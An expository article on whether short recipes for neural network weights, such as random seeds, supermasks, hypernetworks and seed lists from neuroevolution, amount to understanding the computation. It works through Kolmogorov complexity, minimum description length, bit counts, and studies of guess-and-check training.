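# Short descriptions of neural network weights that do not explain the computation: random seeds, supermasks and hypernetworks

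## The claim that a short description amounts to understanding

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of simple arithmetic and a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. For some networks, the whole list can be regenerated from something shorter, such as a single integer that starts a random-number generator, a record of which random numbers to keep, or a second network that outputs the weights. These networks are test cases for an old idea in information theory, that finding a short description of a thing amounts to understanding it.

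### What the weights fix

Most networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The architecture specifies the number of units, the connections between them and the fixed functions. The architecture and the weights are enough to calculate the output for any input.

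One small network has two inputs, x and y, two middle units and one output unit. The first middle unit has the weights 1 and −1, so it computes x − y, or zero if that is negative. The second has the weights −1 and 1, so it computes y − x, or zero if that is negative. The output unit has the weights 1 and 1, so it adds the two results. For the inputs 7 and 4, the middle units produce 3 and 0, and the output is 3. Swapping the inputs swaps the middle values and leaves the output unchanged. Together, the six weights compute the distance between x and y, and anyone who knows this can predict the output for a new pair without doing the multiplications.

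Nobody can understand a large network by reading its weights in this way. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights in 2022, when Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compared understanding them to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. In Olah's analogy, the weights are the program's binary code, the architecture is the machine that runs it, and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) are its memory. A programmer normally writes readable source code and then compiles it, but training produces the weights without any source code, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. The field aims to turn the weights into something like source code. Most of its methods study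 the activations of a running network, but *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a harder task, in which a language model receives only the weights as text.

Olah also argues that nobody can learn a network's behaviour case by case, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input values. Programmers avoid this problem because code is far shorter than a table of everything it does, and they can read the code because memory divides into variables that they can consider one at a time. Olah infers that, for a person to understand a network, its activations must also divide into pieces that can be understood independently.

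That suggests calling a computation interpretable if someone can describe it in parts and steps that are simpler than the raw arithmetic and that correctly predict behaviour. The toy network meets this definition. A printout of a large network's weights is not such a description, because it is the raw arithmetic. Saying that a network "recognises cats" is not enough either, since it names no parts and is a poor guide to how the network will respond to odd photographs.

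A person may therefore have the weights themselves, a recipe for the weights, or an account of what the weights do. A recipe is a short input together with a generator, which is any procedure that turns that input into a full set of weights. For the toy network, one recipe is "write 1 and −1, then the same pair backwards, then 1 twice". Someone could follow it perfectly without learning that the numbers measure distance. The forum post *An Analogy for Interpretability* asks whether someone who memorised every weight of GPT-2, an early language model, could claim to have interpreted it, and answers no on intuition.

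Developers normally have a recipe for reproducing their network's weights. *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld, 1990) notes that anyone with the program for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones, can build an identical classifier from the same training data. Copying a neural network exactly also requires the small random weights it started training from. With the program, the data and those starting weights, a developer can reproduce the trained weights, at least on a machine that rounds in the same way, and still be unable to explain what they do.

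### Measuring the length of a description

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it exactly, given an agreed decoder. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop prints. The first n digits of π look patternless, but a fixed program can print them given n, and specifying n takes only about log n bits. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Among strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than twenty bits.

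Complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If K₁ and K₂ are the complexities of a string x in two general-purpose languages, then

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages and not on x. The reason is that one can write, in the first language, a compiler for the second; any program in the second language then becomes a program in the first at the cost of the compiler's length. For very long strings the constant fades. For one particular string it may decide everything, and Grünwald and Vitányi call a bare figure for a single string's complexity not very meaningful. Someone could design a language with a one-letter command that prints the weights of GPT-2. GPT-2 would then have a description a few bits long, with the missing bits in the compiler. Whoever says that a network has a short recipe therefore has to say which decoder the recipe assumes.

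No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is larger than the second program's length, the second program is a description of the string that is shorter than the shortest possible description, which is a contradiction. A person can show that a string's complexity is low by finding a short program for it, but nobody can prove that a string's complexity is high, except for very small strings, as *Unifying Computing and Cognition* notes. The weights of a trained network may look like noise and still have a short recipe that nobody has found. An undiscovered recipe gives nobody any understanding, so the claim worth examining is about someone who has the recipe.

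The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns these ideas into a rule for choosing between theories. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states the rule as the claim that the best explanation of a set of data comes from the shortest description of the data. In the common two-part form, the preferred model is the one with the smallest total number of bits needed to describe both the model and whatever it leaves unpredicted in the data.

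### The claim in both directions

*Epistemology as Information Theory* (Chaitin, 2005) makes the strongest claim for a link between shortness and understanding: "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" Gregory Chaitin arrived at Kolmogorov complexity independently of Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov. In his view, a theory is a program for calculating the facts, and it succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it explains. Any finite set of facts can be calculated by a program that simply prints them, but that program is as long as the facts and explains nothing.

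Interpretability researchers have adopted a milder version of this claim. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in the data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) characterises explanations by both their compressive power and their ability to communicate understanding that generalises. The bare intuition appears in a comment under *An Analogy for Interpretability*, whose writer was not sure what experts mean by "interpretability" but "would expect something like small Kolmogorov complexity to be involved".

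The intuition conflates two claims. The first is that if someone understands a computation, it has a short description. The second is that if the weights have a short description, anyone who has that description understands the computation.

There is a good case that understanding a domain makes a shorter description of it possible. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes understanding as having a mental model that captures how the parts of a domain depend on one another. Whatever the model predicts need not be stored separately. Kepler found three laws in Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations, and those laws, with a few figures for each planet, could replace a thick book of coordinates. Similarly, an account of a network need only be short compared with a table of all its inputs and outputs, so it may still be very long. Olah warns against hoping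 for a short explanation, and expects understanding a network to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

The claim that a short description amounts to understanding is the converse of the claim that understanding yields a short description, and it needs its own argument. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The catalogue gets shorter, but the stenographer learns nothing about the planets, because the shorthand relies on patterns in Brahe's notation. They conclude that compression always reflects a grasp of some structure but leaves open which structure it is.

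The two claims also differ in subject, since the first is about a description of the computation and the second is about a description of the weights. In Chaitin's terms, a recipe is a theory of the digits in the list of weights, while an account is a theory of the network's behaviour, so a recipe can succeed in producing the digits without explaining the behaviour.

Even a short description of the right subject may be hard to use. In 1917 the logician Jean Nicod derived the propositional logic of *Principia Mathematica* from a single axiom, written with one connective that means "not both". Queloz and Beckmann point out that ordinary reasoning becomes harder in this notation, where "A or B" turns into (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). They grant that the axiom is an advance for someone who studies logic itself, so the value of a short description depends partly on what someone wants to do with it.

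*An Analogy for Interpretability* uses chess as an example. Chess is finite and neither player has hidden information, so one could in principle solve it by building the tree of all possible games and working backwards from the endings. A paragraph is enough to describe the program, but the tree grows quickly, with 20 possible first moves, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first three. As the commenter observed, the full table of winning moves still has low Kolmogorov complexity, provided that a simple rule decides between equally good moves. If the choice were random, the description would have to include every random choice. The reply to the comment was that "low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't automatically yield high interpretability". Someone with the chess program at least knows that every entry in the table is there to reach the best available result, and lacks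 only the means to work out which move does so. Someone with a recipe for a network's weights may not even know what the weights are for.

### An argument from shortness to understanding

Someone who wants to defend the step from shortness to understanding can set out the case as follows.

1. The architecture and the weights together fix the network's output for every input.
2. A recipe that reproduces the weights exactly therefore leaves out nothing about the computation.
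3. A recipe can be much shorter than the weights only if it exploits a pattern in them.
4. The pattern that it exploits is the one that makes the network good at its task.
5. Whatever the recipe still has to list item by item falls into parts whose roles a person can state.
6. A person can follow the steps by which the recipe turns its short input into weights.
7. So a person who holds a short recipe for the weights can state parts and steps that are simpler than the raw arithmetic and that predict behaviour, which is to say that the person understands the computation.

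Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Premise 1 describes how networks work, and premise 2 follows from it. Premise 3 is close to a definition of "pattern". The scarcity of short programs also supports it, because it means that long strings rarely have one.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which tries to apply minimum description length to explanations themselves, gives that premise some support. It splits an explanation's description length into two parts. The first part describes the model's components and their wiring, and the second relates those components to concepts a person already has. Rewriting a model more concisely improves the explanation only if the second part does not grow by more than the first shrinks. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues argue that the two parts often shrink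 together, because they conjecture that the regularities a capable network exploits tend to be ones people use to think about the task. However, their guarantee requires a coding scheme that gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. General-purpose programming languages don't do this, since a call to a random-number generator is among the shortest things one can write in them.

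Random seeds cast doubt on premise 4. A seed is the integer that starts a pseudo-random generator and determines its output. When a seed specifies a network, the pattern that makes the description short is in the generator's arithmetic, which is the same whatever the task. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* lists the output of a typical random-number function alongside the digits of π as strings with covert redundancy. Supermasks cast doubt on premise 5. A supermask is a learned binary mask that keeps some weights of a fixed random network and sets the rest to zero, so that the remaining weights perform a task. Everything that training contributed is in a long list of decisions to keep or drop weights, and the list doesn't assign a role to any of them. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, casts doubt on premise 6 because the procedure that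 produces the weights is itself a network that someone would first have to interpret.

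## Counting the bits of a network that is generated rather than stored

Seeds, masks and hypernetworks are all treated as short descriptions, but their lengths differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Each length also depends on what one counts.

### What belongs in the total

Suppose a sender wants to give a receiver the exact weights of a network. The description consists of everything the receiver needs and does not already have. For a generated network, that means the architecture, the generator's code, the seed and any numbers that training produced, such as a latent vector (a short list of numbers from which the generator produces the weights), the weights of a hypernetwork, or a mask. The code must specify details that are easy to forget, such as how widely the random numbers spread in each layer and the order in which the generator fills the layers. Two software libraries can turn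 the same seed into different numbers, so the receiver also needs the right library.

The length of a description does not include anything the sender and receiver both already have. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues analyse two-part descriptions of a model and its data, and assume that both parties already know the architecture. This assumption is harmless when comparing two networks with the same architecture, or generated weights with stored weights, because the receiver needs the architecture in either case. The generator's code, however, must be counted, because a receiver of stored weights does not need it.

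A total can be misleadingly small if it leaves out a large shared part. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues about RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights. Learning only 200 numbers adapted it to a new task with 90% of the performance of full retraining. At 32 bits each, these numbers take 800 bytes, which is the size of the adaptation alone. To reconstruct the adapted network, a receiver without RoBERTa also needs its original weights, which take about 1.3 GB. Similarly, the total for a hypernetwork that serves many tasks should include the hypernetwork's own weights as well as the few numbers specific to each task.

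### How many networks a short seed can reach

There are 2ᵏ different seeds of k bits, so a given generator can produce at most 2ᵏ networks from them. A cleverer generator can change which networks those are, but it cannot raise the limit.

Similar counting explains why so few strings of any kind can be shortened. A description that is more than c bits shorter than an n-bit string has at most n − c − 1 bits. The number of descriptions of that length or less is

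1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1.

Each description yields one string, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ of those strings can be shortened by more than c bits.

A million weights at 32 bits each make a string of 32 million bits. A generator with a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ of the 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it almost certainly won't reproduce the weights of a network that someone has already trained, unless somebody built the generator with those weights in mind. This limit does not rule out a seed that produces a useful network, because many sets of weights perform the same task about equally well. If one in 2ˢ of a generator's networks is good enough, finding one takes about 2ˢ tries on average, and writing down its seed takes about s bits.

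### What a mask costs

If a mask over N random weights keeps a fraction p of them, the number of possible masks is the number of ways to choose pN weights out of N. Picking out one of them takes

log₂ [ N! / ( (pN)! ((1 − p)N)! ) ] bits.

This is the two-symbol case of a formula that Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, use for the information in an arrangement of symbols. For large m, log₂ m! is close to m log₂ m − m log₂ e. After one substitutes this for each factorial, the terms in log₂ e and log₂ N cancel, which leaves about N × H(p) bits, where

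H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the binary entropy. It equals 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.469 at p = 0.1 and about 0.081 at p = 0.01. Keeping a tenth of the weights costs as much as dropping a tenth.

Standard coding methods come very close to this figure, but simply listing the positions of the weights to keep takes far more space. In a network with a million weights, each position takes 20 bits, so a list of 100,000 takes 250 KB. That is twice the size of a mask with one bit for every weight, and more than four times N × H(p).

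The formula assumes the mask has no pattern beyond the fraction of weights it keeps. A mask that keeps every second weight, for example, has p = 0.5 but can be described in a few words. By the counting argument such masks are very rare, so a trained mask would be one of them only if training favoured patterns. N counts every weight in the random network, including those the mask removes.

### A network of a million weights

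The table gives how many bits each kind of description takes for networks of 1 million and 1 billion weights. These counts leave out the architecture and the code.

| Description | Bits for 1,000,000 weights | Size | Size for 1,000,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at 32 bits | 32,000,000 | 4 MB | 4 GB |
| 64-bit seed | 64 | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |
| 1,000 latent numbers at 8 bits | 8,000 | 1 KB | 1 KB |
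| Mask that keeps half the weights | 1,000,000 | 125 KB | 125 MB |
| Mask that keeps a tenth | about 469,000 | about 59 KB | about 59 MB |
| Hypernetwork of 50,000 parameters at 32 bits | 1,600,000 | 200 KB | 200 KB |

The last column assumes that the same hypernetwork and the same number of latent numbers would be enough for the larger network, which is not guaranteed. The masks also need a seed for the random weights they are applied to, as does the latent vector if its generator uses random numbers, but a seed adds only 8 bytes. Counting the code matters most for the seed description, because a 2,000-character script takes 2 KB, 250 times as much as the seed itself. Almost all of that description is therefore the generator.

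Unlike a seed, a mask grows in proportion to the network. A mask that keeps half the weights is shorter than the hypernetwork for the smaller network, but more than 600 times as long for the larger one. At any size, it takes a thirty-second of the space of the stored weights, assuming a generous 32 bits per weight. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues rounded the weights of five image classifiers and found no large loss of accuracy with about 4 to 6 bits per weight. The mask saves three quarters of the space compared with 4-bit weights and no space compared with one-bit weights.

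A supermask saves the space that learned values would take. An ordinary pruned network that keeps 100,000 trained weights has to store their positions, which take 59 KB, and their values, which take another 400 KB. With a supermask, the seed supplies the values, so only the seed and the 59 KB of positions have to be stored. That is much less than the full network's 4 MB, but the positions are still hundreds of thousands of bits that training had to set.

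### Why a compressor cannot find a seed

A common way to estimate a file's complexity is to compress it. The compressed file and the decompression program together reproduce the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity. There may be a much shorter program of a kind that the compressor cannot produce.

General-purpose compressors such as gzip exploit repeated sequences and symbols that occur more often than others. Good pseudo-random generators produce output with hardly any of these patterns. A network with a million weights generated from a seed takes up 4 MB, and the compressed file is still close to 4 MB. It shrinks slightly because the part of each number that records its rough size varies less than the rest. Yet the seed and a 2 KB script reproduce every bit. Finding that short description from the weights would require guessing the generator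 and then trying the seeds one by one. At a billion seeds a second, trying every 64-bit seed would take nearly 600 years.

A compressor would not find the developer's recipe for trained weights either, which consists of the training program, the data and the random seed. The largest network that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, has 13.7 million weights, or about 55 MB at 32 bits. The 40,000 training pictures take about 31 MB. The recipe is therefore little more than half as long as the weights, even with the pictures uncompressed.

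For Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, the training recipe is longer than the weights. The training text has about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which take 600 GB at two bytes each, while the weights take 4 GB. But the text comes from a public collection, so a receiver who already has a copy needs only the training script and a seed.

### Estimating complexity from small patterns

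Bakhtiarifard and colleagues aim to estimate Kolmogorov complexity more closely than gzip does. They round each weight to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits, and separate the bits into eight grids, one for the leading bits of all the weights, one for the second bits, and so on. They then cut each grid into blocks of 4 by 4 bits and look up each block's score in a table. Earlier researchers compiled such tables by running vast numbers of very small Turing machines (idealised computers) and counting how often they produced each block. If a fraction f of the machines that halt produce a block, its score is −log₂ f, so blocks that are produced often count as simple. A block that occurs n times in a grid adds its score once, plus log₂ n. The estimate is the sum over all eight grids, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report it as a percentage of the estimate for random weights.

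They trained four networks with between 0.6 and 13.7 million weights on Fashion-MNIST. More training data gave higher accuracy and a lower estimate, and the estimate for the largest network fell to about 5% of its initial value. The gzip-compressed size of the raw weights had no meaningful relation to learning. The estimate rose when a network began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They also trained a small network to add numbers modulo 97. It fitted its training examples within a few passes through the data but took about 1,000 passes to get new examples right, and the estimate stayed high until then.

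These results suggest that training leaves regular local patterns in the weights, and that these patterns are related to how well a network generalises. They are much weaker evidence about Kolmogorov complexity. In the paper's comparison of 100 pretrained image models, the random initial weights came from a standard initialisation routine with a fixed seed. A short script can reproduce them exactly, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low, although the paper describes random initial weights as unstructured and incompressible. Training on a large set of pictures has probably raised the complexity, but the paper's method estimates that it fell, because the method cannot detect the seed.

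The estimate also changes with choices that have little to do with the shortest program. Before rounding, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues clip the most extreme weights, which they did not do in an earlier version of the paper. For the leading bits of the 100 models, the median estimate was 89% of the random value when they clipped at the 99.9th percentile, 78% at the 99.99th percentile and 35% without clipping. Without clipping, a few extreme weights stretch the range, so most of the others fall into a handful of middle levels and share their first bits. Listing the weights of one image model, ResNet-18, in a different order also raised the estimate for some of the leading bits by up to 12.5 percentage points, although a one-line program can convert one order into the other.

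Finally, the sum can rank networks, but it is not the length of a description. It records how often each block occurs but not where, so nobody could rebuild the weights from it. There are 65,536 possible blocks, and a grid of about 2.4 million random bits contains roughly 90% of them. Beyond that size, most further blocks repeat earlier ones and add only to the logarithms, so the estimate grows far more slowly than the grid.

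### Measuring how much rounding a network tolerates

Urdshals and colleagues measure compressibility by how compression affects a model's behaviour. They took Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at successive points in training, and rounded the weights to a set of evenly spaced levels. They looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss, the error that training reduces, by no more than 0.5. With 16 levels, each weight takes 4 bits. The tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 in the usual logarithmic units lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 40% on a typical token. The rounded weights therefore specify a similar but somewhat worse network, whereas a description length in the strict sense is for the exact weights.

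They compared this number with the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Around the trained weights is a region where the loss is worse by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For a network with two weights, λ is 1 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the trained values. If one of the weights can instead change without affecting the loss, λ is 1/2.

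An informal argument connects λ to rounding. Rounding places d weights on a grid with spacing h, whose cells have a volume of about hᵈ. The loss stays within the tolerance if the cell around the trained weights fits inside the region. Treating a small enough volume as a sign that it fits, and setting hᵈ equal to ε^λ, gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

A weight needs fewer bits when it can change more without much effect on the loss. The network with an idle weight needs half as many bits as the network in which both weights matter.

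In the experiments, the required number of levels rose with the estimated λ. Straight lines fitted to this relation over selected stretches of training had an R² of 0.98 or more (1 would be a perfect fit). Both quantities also rise during training, so part of the fit may reflect that shared trend. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the levels against training time gives similar curves. When they compressed the models by factorising the weight matrices, the match was looser, and for the largest model the relation flattened late in training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. Estimates of it depend on the settings of the sampling method, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates may be systematically biased.

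The two studies' results on Pythia can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues look for repeated patterns in the digits of the weights, and find that the weights become simpler during training. Urdshals and colleagues measure how precisely the digits must be set to preserve behaviour, and find that the weights become harder to compress. Neither method would detect a seed. A network with a million seeded weights would score close to 100% on the pattern estimate, and even if it tolerated rounding to 2 bits per weight, the rounded copy would take 250 KB.

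## Networks specified by a pseudo-random seed alone

A seed is by far the shortest of these descriptions, but a network made from one is not among the easiest to understand. The seed may be arbitrary, or someone may have tried many seeds and kept one because its network happened to do well.

### From a seed to weights

A pseudo-random generator repeats a fixed calculation. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. Dividing each number by 8 and subtracting 1 gives six weights: −0.25, −0.875, 0, 0.375, 0.25 and −0.375.

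These weights fit the small network that measured the distance between x and y. For positive inputs, the first middle unit now always produces zero and the second produces 0.375y, so the output is about −0.14y and does not depend on x. With seed 8, the output is positive for all positive inputs and depends on both of them. Nothing about the numbers 7 and 8 suggests this difference, so one has to generate the weights and work through them to discover it.

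Practical generators use much larger numbers and scramble them more thoroughly. The software usually scales the results so that units with more inputs get smaller weights.

### A seed taken at random

A pseudo-random generator is secure if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish its output from fair coin tosses noticeably better than guessing. Suppose one network has a million weights produced by a secure generator with a 128-bit seed, and another has a million weights produced by real coin tosses, scaled in the same way. The first can be described by the 16-byte seed plus the code that generates the weights, while the second almost certainly has no description much shorter than its weights.

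Now suppose someone has an interpretation method that sees only the weights and returns an account of what the network does. The method runs in a feasible time, and so does a check on its accounts, such as counting how often an account of limited length predicts the output for fresh inputs. Anyone could turn this method into a test of where a network came from:

1. Run the method on the weights of a network of unknown origin.
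2. Pass the account if it predicts, say, 90% of the outputs.
3. Guess "seeded" if the account passes and "coin tosses" if it fails.

If 60% of seeded networks passed and only 50% of the others did, this test would be right 55% of the time on an even mixture of the two. With a secure generator, the test can't do noticeably better than chance, so the two pass rates must be practically equal. Average scores must be practically equal too, because if they differed, the pass rates would differ at some pass mark.

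The short description therefore does not help such a method. Seeded networks may still be easy to interpret, but if they are, networks with no short description are just as easy.

The argument assumes that secure generators exist. Nobody has proved this, although cryptographers rely on several that have withstood years of attack. Machine-learning software generally uses faster generators that were not designed to be secure. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs of the widely used Mersenne Twister, for example, can calculate all the later ones. A weak generator can also leave patterns that matter to the network. The toy generator repeats itself after 16 numbers, so in a layer whose units have 16 inputs each, every unit gets the same weights. The units then all compute the same output, and a reader who notices this has learned something about the computation. The Mersenne Twister's flaws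 are much subtler, and there is no obvious reason for them to affect a network's behaviour, but the argument does not rule this out.

The argument also does not cover methods that have the seed. Such a method could report "these weights come from seed 81,604", which is short, easy to check and true of hardly any random network. If the check rewarded short descriptions of the weights, the seeded network would easily score higher than a random one. But using the report to predict the network's behaviour requires regenerating the weights and running the network. To do better, a method would need to extract something from the seed other than the weights, and secure generators scramble their seeds so thoroughly that it is hard to see what that could be.

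Finally, the argument is about seeds drawn at random, and a seed that someone selected for its network's performance is not a random draw.

### What selection adds to a seed

Suppose someone labels each of 20 pictures 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then searches for a seed whose network reproduces all 20 labels. If each network matches each label with probability ½, independently of the others, it matches all 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰. The search then takes 2²⁰ tries on average, or about 1,050,000. If the search follows an order agreed with the recipient, the sender can identify the matching seed by its position in that order, which takes about 20 bits.

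A list of the labels also takes 20 bits, so the seed is no shorter than the list it replaces. The network it generates has only a 50% chance of matching a twenty-first label. All of the seed's information about the labels came from testing networks against them.

Most tasks have more structure than coin tosses, and random networks are more likely to compute some functions than others. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by evaluating networks with random weights on a regular grid of inputs. It scored each resulting function by how rapidly it varied across the grid, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well a standard compressor shrank its list of outputs. Nearly all networks with the common ReLU activation, which turns negative sums into zero, computed simple functions by all three measures, and making the networks wider had no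 effect. With some other activations, such as sine waves, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. The bias toward simple functions therefore comes from particular design choices, and Teney and colleagues also built an architecture without it, whose random functions looked like white noise.

This bias can shorten both the search and the description when the task is structured. Suppose a simple rule separates two kinds of picture, and one random network in 1,000 follows the rule closely enough to label 100 training pictures correctly. The search takes about 1,000 tries, and recording which try succeeded takes about 10 bits, far fewer than the 100 bits needed for the labels. The rest of the information comes from the architecture, which the receiver already has and which makes simple rules common among random networks.

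If one of 1,000 seeds chosen in advance produces a network that labels 100 random pictures correctly, that network will probably do well on new pictures too. A network that is wrong on at least 10% of pictures has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, of labelling all 100 correctly. The chance that any of the 1,000 seeds produces such a network and it passes is therefore below 3%. The same reasoning gives no assurance for the 20 coin-toss labels, because the search tries enough networks for one to pass by luck. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe the search as choosing from an effective set of about 1/p functions, where p is the fraction of networks that pass, so the number of examples needed for good generalisation grows with log(1/p). A short position for the winning seed can therefore be evidence that its network will be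 right, but it does not explain how the network computes its answers.

### Guess and check

Researchers have used this kind of search to study why trained networks do well on new data. Large networks can fit their training examples in many ways, most of which might fail on other data. A common explanation is that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours solutions that also work on new data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this by replacing gradient descent with "guess and check", which redraws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly.

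Chiang and colleagues tested guess and check, which draws weights at random until the network labels every training picture correctly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to tell two classes of picture apart after 2 to 32 training examples, and was tested on 10,000 other pictures. Chiang and colleagues note that some settings of the weights label every training picture correctly and every test picture wrongly. Guess and check did not find such settings, and its networks did about as well on the test as networks trained by gradient descent. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. Teney and colleagues credit the architecture instead, because they could reproduce the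 result with a different measure of error but not with their unbiased architecture.

Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with gradient descent within narrow bands of training loss, after rescaling the weights, and acknowledged that gradient descent would otherwise look much better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment with 16 handwritten digits, all zeros and sevens, and 2,000 networks per method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. But such large starting weights make training stall early, and with standard starting weights gradient descent rose to 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of this kind of network does not change its decisions. The best networks must therefore be a small minority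 of those that fit the 16 digits.

The lower figure is the more striking one for short descriptions. If random networks matched labels only by luck, finding one that labeled all 16 digits correctly would take about 65,500 tries, and its position in the sequence could be recorded in about 16 bits. Those bits and a short script would specify a network that gets roughly five out of six new digits right, compared with one out of two by chance.

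Later work suggests that the gap between the two methods depends on the architecture and the amount of data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied simplified networks that reconstruct a matrix from partial measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as some of these networks get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. They also proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as depth increases, for networks without activation functions and with suitably normalised weights.

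Pakman and colleagues used larger training sets of 30, 300 or 600 pictures in ten classes. Drawing networks at random until one fits is impractical at these sizes, since random answers would match 600 such labels once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and they explored them with a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time. They steered the walk away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often, which let them estimate how many networks had each combination. The advantage of gradient descent over picking a fitting network at random generally shrank as the training set grew. At odds of one in 10⁶⁰⁰, the position of a fitting network in a sequence of random ones would take about 250 bytes, much less than the 9.5 KB of weights in the smallest network, but nobody could find it by trying seeds.

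Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a theoretical reason why randomly drawn networks that fit their training data can do well. They consider a network W units wide and D layers deep, with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, w units wide and d layers deep, also explains the data, then with high probability the large network's error rate is at most about wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D weights. With W = 1,000, w = 10 and d = 2, wdWD is a fiftieth of that number. The small network fits inside the large one in very many ways, because most of the extra weights can take any value as long as a few connecting weights stay near zero. The theorem bounds the large network's error rate but does not provide a way to find a small, readable network inside it.

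Searching for seeds is hopeless for networks that do harder tasks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Specifying such a seed would take about 150 MB, more than the 124 MB needed to store the model's 31 million weights at 32 bits each. The method tends to underestimate the chance, so the seed may be shorter than this, but a seed that encoded everything Pythia learned would probably still be long.

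### Networks stored as lists of seeds

A search can go much further if it proceeds in stages. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) trained networks with more than four million weights to play Atari games without gradient descent. The search started with 1,000 random networks and kept the 20 that played best as parents. Each new network was a copy of a randomly chosen parent with a little random noise added to every weight, and the best network also survived unchanged. This process repeated for hundreds of generations.

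A seed determines the noise at each step. If θₙ stands for the weights after n mutations, then

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ ε(τₙ),

where τₙ is the seed, ε(τₙ) is the list of random numbers it produces, one for each weight, and σ is the size of the mutations, 0.002 for the Atari games. The starting seed and the list of mutation seeds are enough to rebuild the network. Such and colleagues used 28-bit seeds, which picked out positions in a large table of random numbers that the receiver also needs. They reported that the lists were 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller than the networks. For four million weights at 32 bits each, that means between 320 and 2,000 bytes. The length depends on the number of mutations and not on the size of the network. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) reuses this encoding. It cannot compress a network that someone trained in another way.

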